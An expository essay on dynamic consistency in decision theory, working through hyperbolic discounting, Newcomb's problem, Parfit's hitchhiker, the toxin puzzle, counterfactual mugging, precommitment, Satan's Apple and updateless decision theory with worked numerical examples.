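# Updateless decision theory and dynamic consistency: how an agent keeps its commitments over time

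## Why a good plan can stop looking good: the problem and its test cases

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Much of it concerns single choices, but an agent that acts over time faces a further difficulty. It can settle on the best plan it can find and then, when the time comes to carry it out, judge that some other act would be better. This change of mind is sensible if the agent has learned something it had not allowed for, but puzzling if everything has gone as foreseen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general pattern, in which each choice in a series can seem well suited to a person's concerns while the series as a whole serves them badly.

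An agent is dynamically consistent when the plan it judges best in advance still seems best to it at each later point where it must act. Economists and philosophers have proposed three main ways to cope when this fails. The agent can decide afresh at each moment and use outside devices, such as contracts and penalties, to hold its later self to what it wants now. It can stick to a plan once it has adopted one. Or it can act at every moment on the rule it would have chosen from its earlier standpoint. The last is *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai set out in 2009 on the forum LessWrong. How well each approach works depends on the source of the inconsistency.

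### Trees, plans and policies

A *decision tree* is a diagram of the choices and chance events an agent may face, in the order they occur. Each point of choice is a *node*. Suppose a woman is considering buying a used car and thinks there is a 50% chance that its engine is sound. The car would be worth 1,000 more to her than its price if the engine is sound, and 1,500 less if it isn't. Before deciding, she will ask a mechanic, whose verdict is right 80% of the time whether or not the engine is sound.

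```
mechanic's verdict
 |
 |-- pass (0.5) --> NODE: buy ------> sound   (0.8)  +1,000
 |                    |               unsound (0.2)  -1,500
 |                    |-- decline -->                     0
 |
 |-- fail (0.5) --> NODE: buy ------> sound   (0.2)  +1,000
                      |               unsound (0.8)  -1,500
                      |-- decline -->                     0
```

She starts with even odds, which are her *prior*, the probabilities an agent assigns before the evidence arrives. *Updating* means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what she has observed. Of every ten such cars, five would be sound, and the mechanic would pass four of the sound cars and one of the unsound ones. A pass therefore raises the probability of a sound engine from 0.5 to 0.8, and a fail lowers it to 0.2.

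The *expected utility* of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. After a pass, buying has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 1,500 = 500, and declining has 0. After a fail, buying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 1,000 − 0.8 × 1,500 = −1,000.

A *plan* is a statement, made in advance, of what to do at each later node of a given decision tree, for example "buy after a pass, decline after a fail". A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, including those it never makes. For the car buyer, the plan and the policy are the same. They differ when an agent lands in a situation it never foresaw. The agent then has no plan, but it still has a policy, because there is a fact about what it would do on each observation.

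The buyer can compare her policies *ex ante*, before the evidence arrives. On average, always buying is worth −250, never buying 0, buying only after a fail −500, and buying only after a pass 250, so the last policy is best. She will still want to follow it when she hears the mechanic's verdict, so she is dynamically consistent, even though she does not yet know whether she will end up with a car.

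Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, formally define dynamic consistency. They treat a decision rule as a function δ from data z to actions. A criterion of choice is dynamically consistent if, for every rule δ* that is optimal ex ante, the action δ*(z) is still optimal after the agent observes z, leaving aside data that have probability zero. In one of their examples of a failure, a regulator publishes a rule for approving new drugs and then rejects a drug whose trial data meet every condition in the rule.

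Decision theorists disagree about what "the probability of this outcome if I do that" should mean when calculating expected utility. An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* (EDT) chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on its choosing that act, so it treats its own act as evidence about the world. An agent that follows *causal decision theory* (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The two theories agree about the car buyer, because buying a car neither affects the condition of its engine nor provides evidence about it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares them using a general formula in which the agent evaluates its acts given everything it has observed so far, so followers of either theory update on their observations before they choose.

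### Preferences that shift with time

The modern study of inconsistency goes back to a puzzle about saving. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period in whatever way seems best today, but is free to reconsider later. He found that such a person generally won't keep to the plan, even if all his forecasts of his own desires and means turn out right. Strotz attributed this to discounting, which is giving a satisfaction less weight because it lies in the future.

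Strotz separated two reasons for the weight a man might give to drinking champagne next 26 September. The date may be his birthday, which matters as much to him in March as in August. Or the date may count for less because it is far away, in which case its weight changes as it gets closer. Only this dependence on distance can make a plan he once thought best look worse to him later.

A good plan can stop looking good to an agent that values a reward of size A, delayed by D days, at A/(1 + D). Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. For example, suppose the agent can have a reward of 60 on day 10 or 100 on day 11.

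| Day of judgement | Value of 60 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 11 | Preferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 60/11 = 5.45 | 100/12 = 8.33 | 100 |
| Day 9 | 60/2 = 30 | 100/3 = 33.33 | 100 |
| Day 10 | 60/1 = 60 | 100/2 = 50 | 60 |

For nine days the agent plans to wait for the larger reward, but on the tenth it takes the smaller one, even though it has learned nothing new and the rewards have not changed. When both rewards are far off, waiting one extra day for the larger one hardly lowers its value, because the denominator in the discount formula only rises from eleven to twelve. Once the smaller reward is available immediately, the same extra day halves the value of the larger one.

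With exponential discounting this cannot happen. Let the value be A × k^D, where k is a fixed number between 0 and 1. On any day up to the tenth, the larger reward is worth (100/60) × k times as much as the smaller one, because each extra day of waiting reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. If k is 0.9, the larger reward is worth one and a half times the smaller on days 0, 9 and 10. If k is 0.5, the agent is very impatient but still consistent, because it prefers the 60 throughout.

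Strotz proved that, in general, a person who keeps reconsidering his plan will keep confirming it if and only if he discounts the future at a constant rate. The weight he gives a future date depends on how far away it is, so the weights change as time passes. He keeps confirming the plan only if the weights of all future dates change by the same factor, which happens only with discount functions of the form k^D. Strotz saw no reason to think that people naturally discount this way. He guessed that most are born with a tendency to overvalue what is near and that upbringing trains many of them out of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychological experiments suggest that humans and other animals often reverse their preferences as a small early reward comes close. Its example is a worker who always intends to save for retirement but, at each opportunity, prefers one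 more small indulgence first.

Strotz concluded that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". On this reading, the agent on day 0 and the agent on day 10 are like two people who want different things, and neither has an obvious claim to speak for both.

An agent whose preferences never change can also be inconsistent if those preferences do not fit expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A. He pays a dollar for each of three trades and ends up with the computer he started with. Lim and Park note that inconsistency can come from beliefs too, as with an agent who holds several priors at once and judges each decision rule by the prior least favourable to it.

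### Why ordinary evidence causes no trouble

The next agent has none of these peculiarities. She has one prior and one fixed utility function, updates by conditioning on what she observes, and forgets nothing. A short proof shows that, in ordinary circumstances, learning cannot turn her against her plan, even though her probabilities after the news differ from those she had when she chose it.

Write f for a policy, z for a possible observation, f(z) for the act that the policy assigns to it, and θ for the facts about which the agent is uncertain. The value of the policy ex ante is a sum with one term for each possible observation:

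```
V(f) = sum over all z of   P(z) × E[ u(f(z), θ) | z ]
```

Each term is the probability of an observation z times the expected utility, given z, of the act f(z) that the policy assigns to z. The act f(z) appears only in the term for z, and the agent can combine any act on one observation with any act on another. She therefore maximizes the sum by maximizing each term separately. Since P(z) is a fixed positive number, it doesn't affect which act is best. The best act is the one with the highest expected utility given z, and she will choose this same act once she has observed z and updated, so the best policy in advance assigns to each observation the act that is best afterwards.

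The car buyer's figures follow this pattern. Her policy is worth 0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × 0 = 250, and she can decide what to do after a pass without considering what she would have done after a fail.

Lim and Park treat the consistency of an agent with a single prior as a well-known result. They also explicitly state the assumption that decision rules can be combined freely. Whenever two rules are available, so is the rule that follows one on some data and the other on the rest. An agent who forgets may lack that freedom, because she cannot assign different acts to situations she cannot tell apart. A later section discusses this kind of agent.

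In the standard setting, conditioning is also the only way of updating that keeps an agent consistent. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, credit this result to Ghirardato (2002). He considered agents who maximise expected utility both before and after learning which of several non-overlapping possibilities holds. He showed that, under some regularity conditions, Bayesian updating is equivalent to a condition of dynamic consistency. If the car buyer instead left her probability at 0.5 after hearing that the mechanic had passed the car, she would value buying at −250 and reject a purchase that her own plan prescribed.

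### A world that responds to what the agent would do

The proof depends on each act appearing only in its own term. This holds when a mechanic inspects an engine, because his verdict doesn't depend on what his customer will do with it. It can fail when the agent faces a *predictor*, which is anyone or anything that responds to a forecast of what the agent would do. What she would do on observing z may then affect how likely she is to observe z, or her payoff in a branch where she observes something else. In either case f(z) appears in more than one place in the sum, and the agent can no longer maximise the sum term by term. The best overall policy can therefore include an act that makes things worse at the node where she performs it.

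The most famous predictor appears in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the prediction was that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind, and nothing otherwise. A follower of EDT takes only the opaque box, since her expected gain is $990,000 given that choice and $11,000 given that she takes both. A follower of CDT reasons that her choice can't change what is already in the opaque box and that both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, so she takes both and usually finds the opaque one empty.

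The follower of CDT is also dynamically inconsistent here. Before the prediction, she would have accepted a binding commitment to take one box, because her commitment could still cause the predictor to fill the box. The follower of EDT has no such conflict with her earlier self in Newcomb's problem, but in each of the next three stories, an agent who updates on what she knows runs into trouble under either theory.

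### Parfit's hitchhiker

This case is named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver stops and offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the bargain after they arrive, but she is very good at telling when people lie; Yudkowsky and Soares put her accuracy at 99%. Rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the agent. To keep the problem simple, we assume the agent values her life and her money, but not gratitude or keeping her word.

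While the agent is in the desert, paying $1,000 later looks like an excellent bargain, because the rescue is worth a thousand times as much. Once she reaches the city, she has already been rescued. Paying will not cause her to have been saved, so an agent who follows CDT keeps the money. An agent who follows EDT also keeps it, because she already knows she is in the city, and conditional on paying she is only $1,000 poorer. If the agent can foresee this while she is still in the desert, she cannot sincerely promise to pay, and the driver notices and leaves without her.

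On both the day of the rescue and the day after, the agent most prefers being alive with the $1,000, then being alive and $1,000 poorer, then being dead, but by the second day the outcomes still open to her have changed. The proof for ordinary cases fails here because P(z), the probability that she finds herself in the city, depends on what she would do there.

According to the explanatory web page *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the problem arises even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces, as long as the agent values the shift in her chance of survival at more than the fee. If she values her life at $1,000,000, a shift of a tenth of a percentage point is worth $1,000.

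Many people feel that the agent should pay, but it is less clear how far to trust that feeling. Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend a rival to both CDT and EDT, also think she should pay. They compare the story with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in the large box if and only if she forecast that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. This problem has the same structure as the desert case, with the $1 million in place of the rescue and the $1,000 in place of the fee. Yet the most common view is that an agent who sees both boxes full should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the story of the driver has moral overtones, since an agent who keeps her money betrays someone who saved her life, and that these overtones may be influencing people's judgement.

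### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) poses the same difficulty without the driver or the danger. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink the toxin the following afternoon. A brain scanner of proven reliability will check your intention at midnight, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You are then free to change your mind, and you keep the money whether or not you drink the toxin.

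Most people would gladly accept a day of illness for a million dollars, so the offer looks good at first. But you know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon the payment will be settled, and drinking will only make you ill. You would do best to intend at midnight to drink and then decline, but you can't plan to do this, because if you plan to decline, you don't intend to drink. At most, in Kavka's phrase, you "intend to intend" to drink.

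Kavka ruled out the ways around this. You may not promise someone who would hold you to it that you will drink, or arrange to lose your fortune or be shot by a hired gunman if you don't. You also may not have a hypnotist implant the intention or arrange to forget the relevant facts. The first three methods would give your later self a new reason to drink, and the other two would tamper with your mind, but the contract requires a plain intention.

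Kavka's diagnosis rests on the view that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act. If it were a command you gave yourself, you could collect the million by issuing it at midnight. But although you have an enormous reason to *intend* to drink, you have no reason to drink, and a reason to intend does not produce an intention, much as a reward for believing something does not produce the belief. When reasons to intend and reasons to act diverge, he wrote, the agent must lose the rationality of her act, the rationality of her intention, or some other part of her rationality, such as her correct belief that she need not drink to be paid.

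The scanner reads only the agent's present state of mind, which depends on what she expects to do in the afternoon. A clear-headed person who expects to decline therefore fails the test. The conflict is otherwise the same as the hitchhiker's. Before midnight, being someone who will drink means gaining a million dollars and having a bad day, but by the afternoon drinking brings only the bad day. Opinions differ more about this case than about the hitchhiker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no widespread agreement that a plausible account of rationality would have the agent drink, and some philosophers consider it a flaw in a theory if it implies that she should.

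### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker who pays has already had her ride, and the person who drinks the toxin already has a million dollars. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), a LessWrong post, describes a case in which the agent who pays gets nothing. Omega, a perfectly honest and accurate predictor, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you were someone who would hand over the $100 on tails. You will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on your answer.

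Before the toss, an agent who will pay on tails can expect 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars, and an agent who will refuse can expect nothing. After the toss, the agent knows that the coin came up tails. She updates, the branch with the $10,000 drops to probability zero, and what remains is a request for $100 with nothing in return. Followers of CDT and EDT both refuse. (The puzzle assumes that the agent gives no weight to the possibility that she is herself a simulation which Omega is running in order to make its forecast. If she did, she might have an ordinary reason to pay.)

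Here each observation has probability one half whatever the agent's policy, and the proof for ordinary cases fails because of the payoffs instead. The term for heads includes $10,000 that depends on what she would do on tails. If she updates on seeing tails, she considers only that branch and leaves the $10,000 out of her calculation.

An agent who knew about the game in advance could protect her expected gain, for example by signing a contract with a third party under which she loses $1,000 if she refuses to give Omega $100. She would then pay Omega willingly. Nesov ruled this out by having the agent learn of the game only after the coin has landed. She therefore had no chance to plan or commit, and she never faced the choice from the earlier standpoint, where paying looks good.

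A reader who believes that every physical possibility comes true in some parallel world might pay for the sake of a counterpart who saw heads. To rule out this reason too, Nesov added a postscript asking readers to suppose that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in all but a negligible fraction of worlds, so that practically no one anywhere receives the $10,000. He then asked whether an agent is winning or losing by giving up the $100 for a benefit that exists only in a situation that did not occur, and he left the question to his readers.

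## Deciding afresh at each moment, and binding yourself from outside

In counterfactual mugging, an agent must decide whether to pay $100 because of an outcome she knows did not occur. On one view of choice over time, she should keep the money, because what she should do now depends only on what she now believes, wants and can do. An earlier plan matters only if it has changed one of these, for example by attaching a penalty to breaking it. An agent who decides afresh in this way can still influence her later self by forecasting what that self will do and, if she dislikes the forecast, changing the options it will have.

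### Why only the present might count

Decision theorists call the central idea *separability*. At each node of a decision tree, a separable agent chooses as she would if the branches growing from that node were the whole tree. The economist Peter Hammond made a condition of this kind a foundation of his work on dynamic choice in the 1970s and 1980s. Once Parfit's hitchhiker reaches the city, the remaining tree has two branches, paying the driver $1,000 and keeping it. The desert and the risk of dying there belong to the earlier part of the tree, so they don't affect a separable agent's choice. A city resident who valued only her life and her money would have no reason to give a passing driver $1,000, and a separable hitchhiker with the same values would have no reason to either.

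The main argument for separability is that an agent directly controls only what she does at the present choice point. On this view, which Schwarz (2021) defends in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, she should treat her future acts as she would another person's, as things to predict and perhaps influence.

The philosopher Brian Hedden has turned this comparison between later selves and other people into a general theory of rationality. His *Time-Slice Rationality* defends two theses about what a *time-slice*, a person as she is at a single moment, ought to believe. The first, *Synchronicity*, is that the attitudes you ought to have now do not directly depend on your attitudes at other times, though past attitudes can matter indirectly by affecting your present state of mind. The second, *Impartiality*, is that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times play the same role as your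 beliefs about other people's attitudes.

Both theses seem to conflict with an obvious difference between one person changing his mind and several people disagreeing. Hedden imagines Frank, a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new, and a conference where a dozen physicists hold a dozen different interpretations. Only Frank seems irrational. Hedden replies that the physicists may differ because they have different evidence. If they all had the same evidence, as Frank does all day, they too would have to agree. On this view, Frank is irrational because most of his beliefs do not fit the evidence he has when he holds them. This reply assumes that a body of evidence supports only one set of beliefs. If the same evidence can allow several reasonable opinions, Frank is harder to fault.

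Hedden's first argument uses a puzzle about personal identity. A woman enters a teletransporter in New York, which scans and vaporises her body and creates two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original woman. But Hedden argues that we need only know what evidence the Los Angeles duplicate has to work out what she ought to believe, so the requirements of rationality should not mention personal identity. His other argument is that being rational means believing and behaving sensibly given your perspective on the world, which consists of your present mental state. He concludes that even the rule of updating by conditioning, which ties your probabilities to those you held earlier, should be replaced by a rule about which probabilities your present evidence supports. People who follow such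 a rule will still be fairly coherent over time, but only as a by-product.

That paper deals with belief. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* applies the same idea to action, using the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. An agent who sees that the large box is full cannot make it more likely to be full by leaving the $1,000 behind. A policy of leaving the money has a higher expected payoff only for someone who is uncertain about the contents, and she no longer is. She may have intended beforehand to leave it, but DiGiovanni thinks an earlier intention doesn't oblige her to act, just as one person's endorsement of a social norm doesn't oblige everyone else to follow it.

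People do carry out intentions that have become unattractive, such as going to the gym after work. DiGiovanni argues that in everyday cases, what someone did earlier makes following through easier or backing out more unpleasant. Someone who has already packed a bag and pictured the results finds it easier to exercise than to go home, and someone who has promised to keep a secret would feel guilty about telling it. These are present reasons, so they fit the view. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) raises a different objection. It argues for at least one requirement that spans time, namely to fill in the details of one's partial plans. A person who has decided to spend August in Italy should at some point work out how to get there. Even if this is right, the exception is modest, because a duty to fill in a plan is weaker than a duty to carry it out when one would now rather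 do something else. Only the stronger duty would make the hitchhiker pay.

### Naive and sophisticated choice

An agent who decides afresh at each moment can be *naive* or *sophisticated*. A naive agent picks the plan that looks best now, takes its first step, and assumes that her later self will carry out the rest. A sophisticated agent forecasts what she will want at later nodes and chooses the best plan that she will carry out.

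The agent from the previous section, who values a reward of size A delayed by D days at A/(1 + D), shows the difference. Suppose on day 0 she must put some money into one of two accounts. The locked account pays 80 on day 11. The open account pays 100 on day 11, but she can close it on day 10 and get 60 that day instead.

```
day 0 NODE
 |
 |-- locked account ------------------------> 80 on day 11
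 |
 |-- open account --> day 10 NODE
                       |-- close it --------> 60 on day 10
                       |-- wait ------------> 100 on day 11
```

On day 0 the three outcomes are worth 80/12 = 6.67, 60/11 = 5.45 and 100/12 = 8.33 to her. If she is naive, she chooses the open account, intending to wait for the 100. But on day 10 her preference reverses as before, so she closes the account and gets the 60, which she ranked last on day 0.

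If she is sophisticated, she uses *backward induction*, solving the tree from its last nodes to its first. She will close the account at the day 10 node, so she replaces that node with its result, 60 on day 10, which is worth 5.45 to her on day 0. The locked account is worth 6.67 to her on day 0, so she takes it.

Her foresight protects her from the trap, but it does not get her what she wants most. She was physically able to open the open account, wait, and collect 100 on day 11, an outcome worth 8.33 to her. She settles for 6.67 because she treats what she will do on day 10 as a fact she cannot change.

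Sophisticated choice can also lead to an apparently inferior sequence of acts even when the agent's preferences never change. Schwarz discusses an example from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The agent faces a smaller version of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if and only if a very reliable predictor forecast that she would take it alone. After choosing and before seeing what is in the opaque box, she must bet on whether the forecast was accurate. A bet on accuracy wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on inaccuracy wins $75 or loses $25.

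| Sequence of acts | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on accuracy | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on inaccuracy | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet on accuracy | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet on inaccuracy | $175 | −$25 |

Reasoning backwards from the bet, the agent expects to bet on accuracy because she trusts the predictor. On the version of CDT that Schwarz favours, she then takes one box and expects $125. Yet she would get $50 more, whatever the forecast was, by taking both boxes and betting on inaccuracy. If she takes both boxes and bets on accuracy, she would likewise have got $50 more in either case by taking one box and betting on inaccuracy. Ahmed argues that this undermines the usual case for CDT. Its followers take both boxes in Newcomb's problem because they refuse to choose an act that they know to be worse than some identifiable alternative,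 and he thinks they should refuse such sequences of acts too.

Schwarz answers that the agent never chooses a sequence. The sequence that would pay $50 more than hers differs from it at both stages. If she took both boxes at the first stage, she would still bet on accuracy at the second, and would probably finish with $25. Two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma are in a similar position. They would both have done better if both had cooperated, but each did as well as possible with the one choice she had. The payoffs support Schwarz, because an agent disposed to take both boxes and bet on inaccuracy would usually lose $25, the predictor having foreseen that she would take both.

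### Penalties, removed options and the mast

The saver with two accounts can do better than settle for 80 by using a *precommitment*, an arrangement made now that removes a later option or changes its payoff. Suppose that on day 0 she can attach a penalty to closing the open account early. On day 10 she will value the 100 due a day later at 50, and closing the account would give her 60 minus the penalty, so any penalty above 10 will make her wait. With a penalty of 15, closing the account would give her only 45, so she waits, receives the 100 and never pays the penalty. On day 0 the arrangement raises the value of her prospects from 6.67 to 8.33, so she would pay up to 1.67 that day to set it up.

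The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a workplace pension scheme of this type, which pays part of a worker's salary into a retirement fund, charges a significant penalty for withdrawals and requires a month's notice from anyone who wants to leave. Unlike the penalty, the notice period helps by making the worker decide while the tempting purchase is still a month away, when she still prefers to save. A worker without such a scheme might promise a friend that she will save, if she hates breaking promises enough for this to change what she later wants to do.

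Removing an option is more drastic than penalizing it. Ulysses, the hero of Homer's *Odyssey*, wanted to hear the Sirens' song but expected it to lure him into danger, so he had his companions tie him to the mast and told them to resist his attempts to get free. A penalty gives the later self a reason to cooperate but still lets it choose, whereas the ropes worked no matter what Ulysses wanted once he heard the song.

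An agent can also change the self that will make the later choices. In a story by Parfit, retold in the Encyclopedia, an armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all anyway, so that they cannot describe the getaway car. He deliberately takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and he reels about the room, inviting the robber to kill the children. Taking the drug is rational because threats can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber's best course is to leave before the police arrive.

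All these devices have a drawback, even if it is only the trouble of arranging them, and this raises a difficulty for anyone who relies on them. DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who asks why the hitchhiker in the desert doesn't just pay, if she would be willing to rig up a bomb that blows off her arm unless she does. DiGiovanni replies by imagining that the hitchhiker's mother, who cares about her daughter's survival as much as the daughter does, meets them in the city, and the driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that the mother burn $5. She has no reason to do it, because her daughter is already safe. The comparison will persuade those who already think of a later self as another person. Those who think the hitchhiker made a bargain and must now keep it will say that her mother was never party to it.

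### Satan's Apple

Ulysses needed the ropes because he expected the song to distort his wishes. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) argues that the power to bind oneself can be just as valuable to someone who stays perfectly rational and whose values never change. Its main example is Satan's Apple, which *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) restates with numbers.

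Satan cuts an apple in half, then cuts one of the halves in half, and so on without end. He offers Eve the first piece after one minute, the next 30 seconds later, the next 15 seconds after that, and so on. After two minutes, he has offered her all of them. Eating the first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and the whole apple 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden, which is worth −10. There is no penalty for accepting a finite number.

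Suppose Eve cannot bind herself and is sure that accepting or declining one piece will not affect what she does about the others. When Satan offers the first piece, she reasons that she will accept either finitely many or infinitely many of the rest. If she accepts finitely many, one more piece won't get her expelled, and if she accepts infinitely many, declining this one won't save her. Either way, she gains 1/2 by accepting. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she accepts them all and finishes with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have finished with 0 if she had declined every piece, and with 1,023/1,024 if she had stopped after ten.

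Foresight does not help Eve. She cannot use backward induction, because there is no last piece to reason back from. Even if she correctly predicts that she will take every piece, she still has no reason to decline the one in front of her. Planning to take the first million pieces and then stop does not help either, because when Satan offers the next one, she will again do better by taking it.

Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve is rationally required to get herself expelled in this situation. To make this easier to accept, they replace her with an infinite series of advisers, one for each piece, who sit in separate cubicles and care only about her interests. Adviser 37 is certain that his advice won't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. Each adviser reasons correctly, but their combined advice gets her expelled. A follower of EDT could object that if the advisers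 think alike, adviser 37's refusal is evidence that the others will refuse too. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists, so they don't count this evidence as a reason to refuse.

Eve's position changes if her present choice can influence her later ones. If she were confident that refusing the first piece would cause her to refuse all the others, and that taking it would cause her to take them all, she should refuse it. But the influence would have to be extremely reliable. If she still had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of accepting each later piece, she would be practically certain to accept infinitely many of them. If she could bind herself perfectly, she could commit at the start to taking the first million pieces and no more. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that agents in certain situations suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self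 bind".

They also consider the reply that Eve's sequence of choices is irrational even though no single choice in it is. They reject it because people face decisions one at a time, and a rule that applied only to the whole sequence would give Eve no reason to choose differently at any point in it.

### The Binding Principle

Meacham draws a general rule from this defence, which he calls the *Binding Principle*. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He notes that "binding" could mean either having extra options, each of which leads straight to the outcome that some course of action would have produced, or having the willpower to carry out any plan. The claim that followers of standard decision theory do better if they can bind themselves makes sense only if binding means having extra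 options. Willpower alone would not help, because an agent who carried out a plan against the theory's advice would no longer be following the theory.

Meacham also applies the principle to an example that Arntzenius devised against EDT, in which an agent bets on ten baseball games and the Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. A follower of EDT backs the Red Sox whatever she hears, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. Over ten games she can expect to win once, lose nine times and finish $7 down. A follower of CDT ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees every time and can expect to finish $7 up. But a follower of EDT who could bind herself would commit to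 the Yankees before hearing any forecast, so by the Binding Principle her losses do not count against EDT.

The principle helps followers of CDT less. Meacham describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born. None of the agent's commitments can affect the forecast, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes and usually gets only $1,000, even if she can bind herself. The principle that Arntzenius and colleagues propose therefore defends CDT in Eve's case but doesn't answer the best-known objection to it, and it also defeats one of the best replies to EDT.

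Meacham thinks the principle is false anyway. He compares it with a defence of CDT that some philosophers have offered in response to a story known as Death in Damascus. A man must choose between spending tomorrow in Damascus and spending it in Aleppo. Death has already written down the city where she will look for him, based on a highly reliable forecast. If the man follows CDT, each time he leans towards one city he becomes more confident that Death will be there, and the other city looks better. The instability disappears if he can choose by tossing a coin that Death cannot predict, which gives him an even chance of surviving. Decision theorists call a choice that depends on a chance device a *mixed act*. According to the defence, only agents who lack mixed acts face the instability, so it does not count against CDT.

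Meacham objects that this changes the subject. A man with an unpredictable coin has options that the original man lacked, and much better prospects. If a theory gives bad advice in the original case, good advice in some other case does not make up for it. Omniscience would also be desirable, he remarks, but we do not ignore a theory's faults just because omniscient agents would never encounter them. The power to bind herself would likewise give Eve options that she lacked, so to say that she would have been fine with that power is only to say that she would have been fine in a different situation.

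The defence may sound reasonable because of a weaker principle, that a theory should not be faulted for a result that *no* theory could avoid without binding. Meacham accepts this principle, but it does not protect the standard theory, because other rules keep Eve in the Garden even when she cannot bind herself. One of them, which Meacham constructs and which resembles updateless decision theory, prescribes the acts she would have wanted to bind herself to.

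His argument succeeds against the Binding Principle as a blanket exemption. It is weaker against the reasoning about Eve's individual choices, which a defender can still rely on. Even if Eve would stop after a hundred pieces under some rule, that does not show she has a reason to decline piece 101 when declining it can only leave her worse off. The defender can also accept that the disaster is a real drawback and argue that the alternatives have worse ones. Meacham himself allows that standard decision theory may be the best available overall, and he describes a drawback of his own rule. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. Under his rule she goes to the bar, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, whereas a sophisticated agent would stay at home.

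One can also blame the infinite number of offers. In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek trace the trouble to a sudden drop in value at the limit. The pieces Eve accepts bring her closer and closer to a total of 1, but accepting all of them leaves her far below that. No finite agent will face such a series of offers. But this reply applies only to the apple case, since Parfit's hitchhiker also suffers from being unable to bind herself, and her case involves only two people and one payment.

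### Rewriting your own decision rule

Most precommitments cover one foreseen temptation, but in the extreme case an agent replaces the rule by which she makes all her later decisions. Meacham's formal account of binding covers this case. It gives the agent a binding act for every *comprehensive strategy*, which is a function that assigns an act to each decision problem she could face. An agent who rewrites herself chooses one of these functions and becomes an agent who follows it.

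Suppose a follower of CDT gains this ability on day 10 and knows that she will face Newcomb's problem on day 20. The sums and the predictor's 99% accuracy are the same as in the previous section. The predictor examines her once and immediately fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. On day 10 she must decide which rule to write for day 20. If the examination took place on day 5, let q be the probability she assigns on day 10 to the box already being full.

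| Rule she writes on day 10 | Value if the predictor examines her on day 15 | Value if the predictor examined her on day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | q × $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

If the examination takes place on day 15, writing the rule "take one box" on day 10 works like any commitment made before the forecast. It causes an expected gain of $979,000, so CDT recommends it. If the examination took place on day 5, nothing she writes on day 10 can change the contents, so q is the same in both rows, and writing "take both boxes" is better by $1,000 whatever q is. A follower of CDT who can make her new rule depend on the date will therefore take one box from predictors who examined her after day 10 and both boxes from those who examined her before it.

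This costs her a great deal against the earlier predictors. On day 5 the predictor could foresee what she would write on day 10, and so usually left the box empty. She does no better than a follower of CDT who cannot rewrite herself. She can work this out on day 10, but it won't change her mind, because she treats the day 5 forecast as a fact about the past. A follower of EDT in her place would write "take one box" in both cases, because writing it would be evidence that the box was full.

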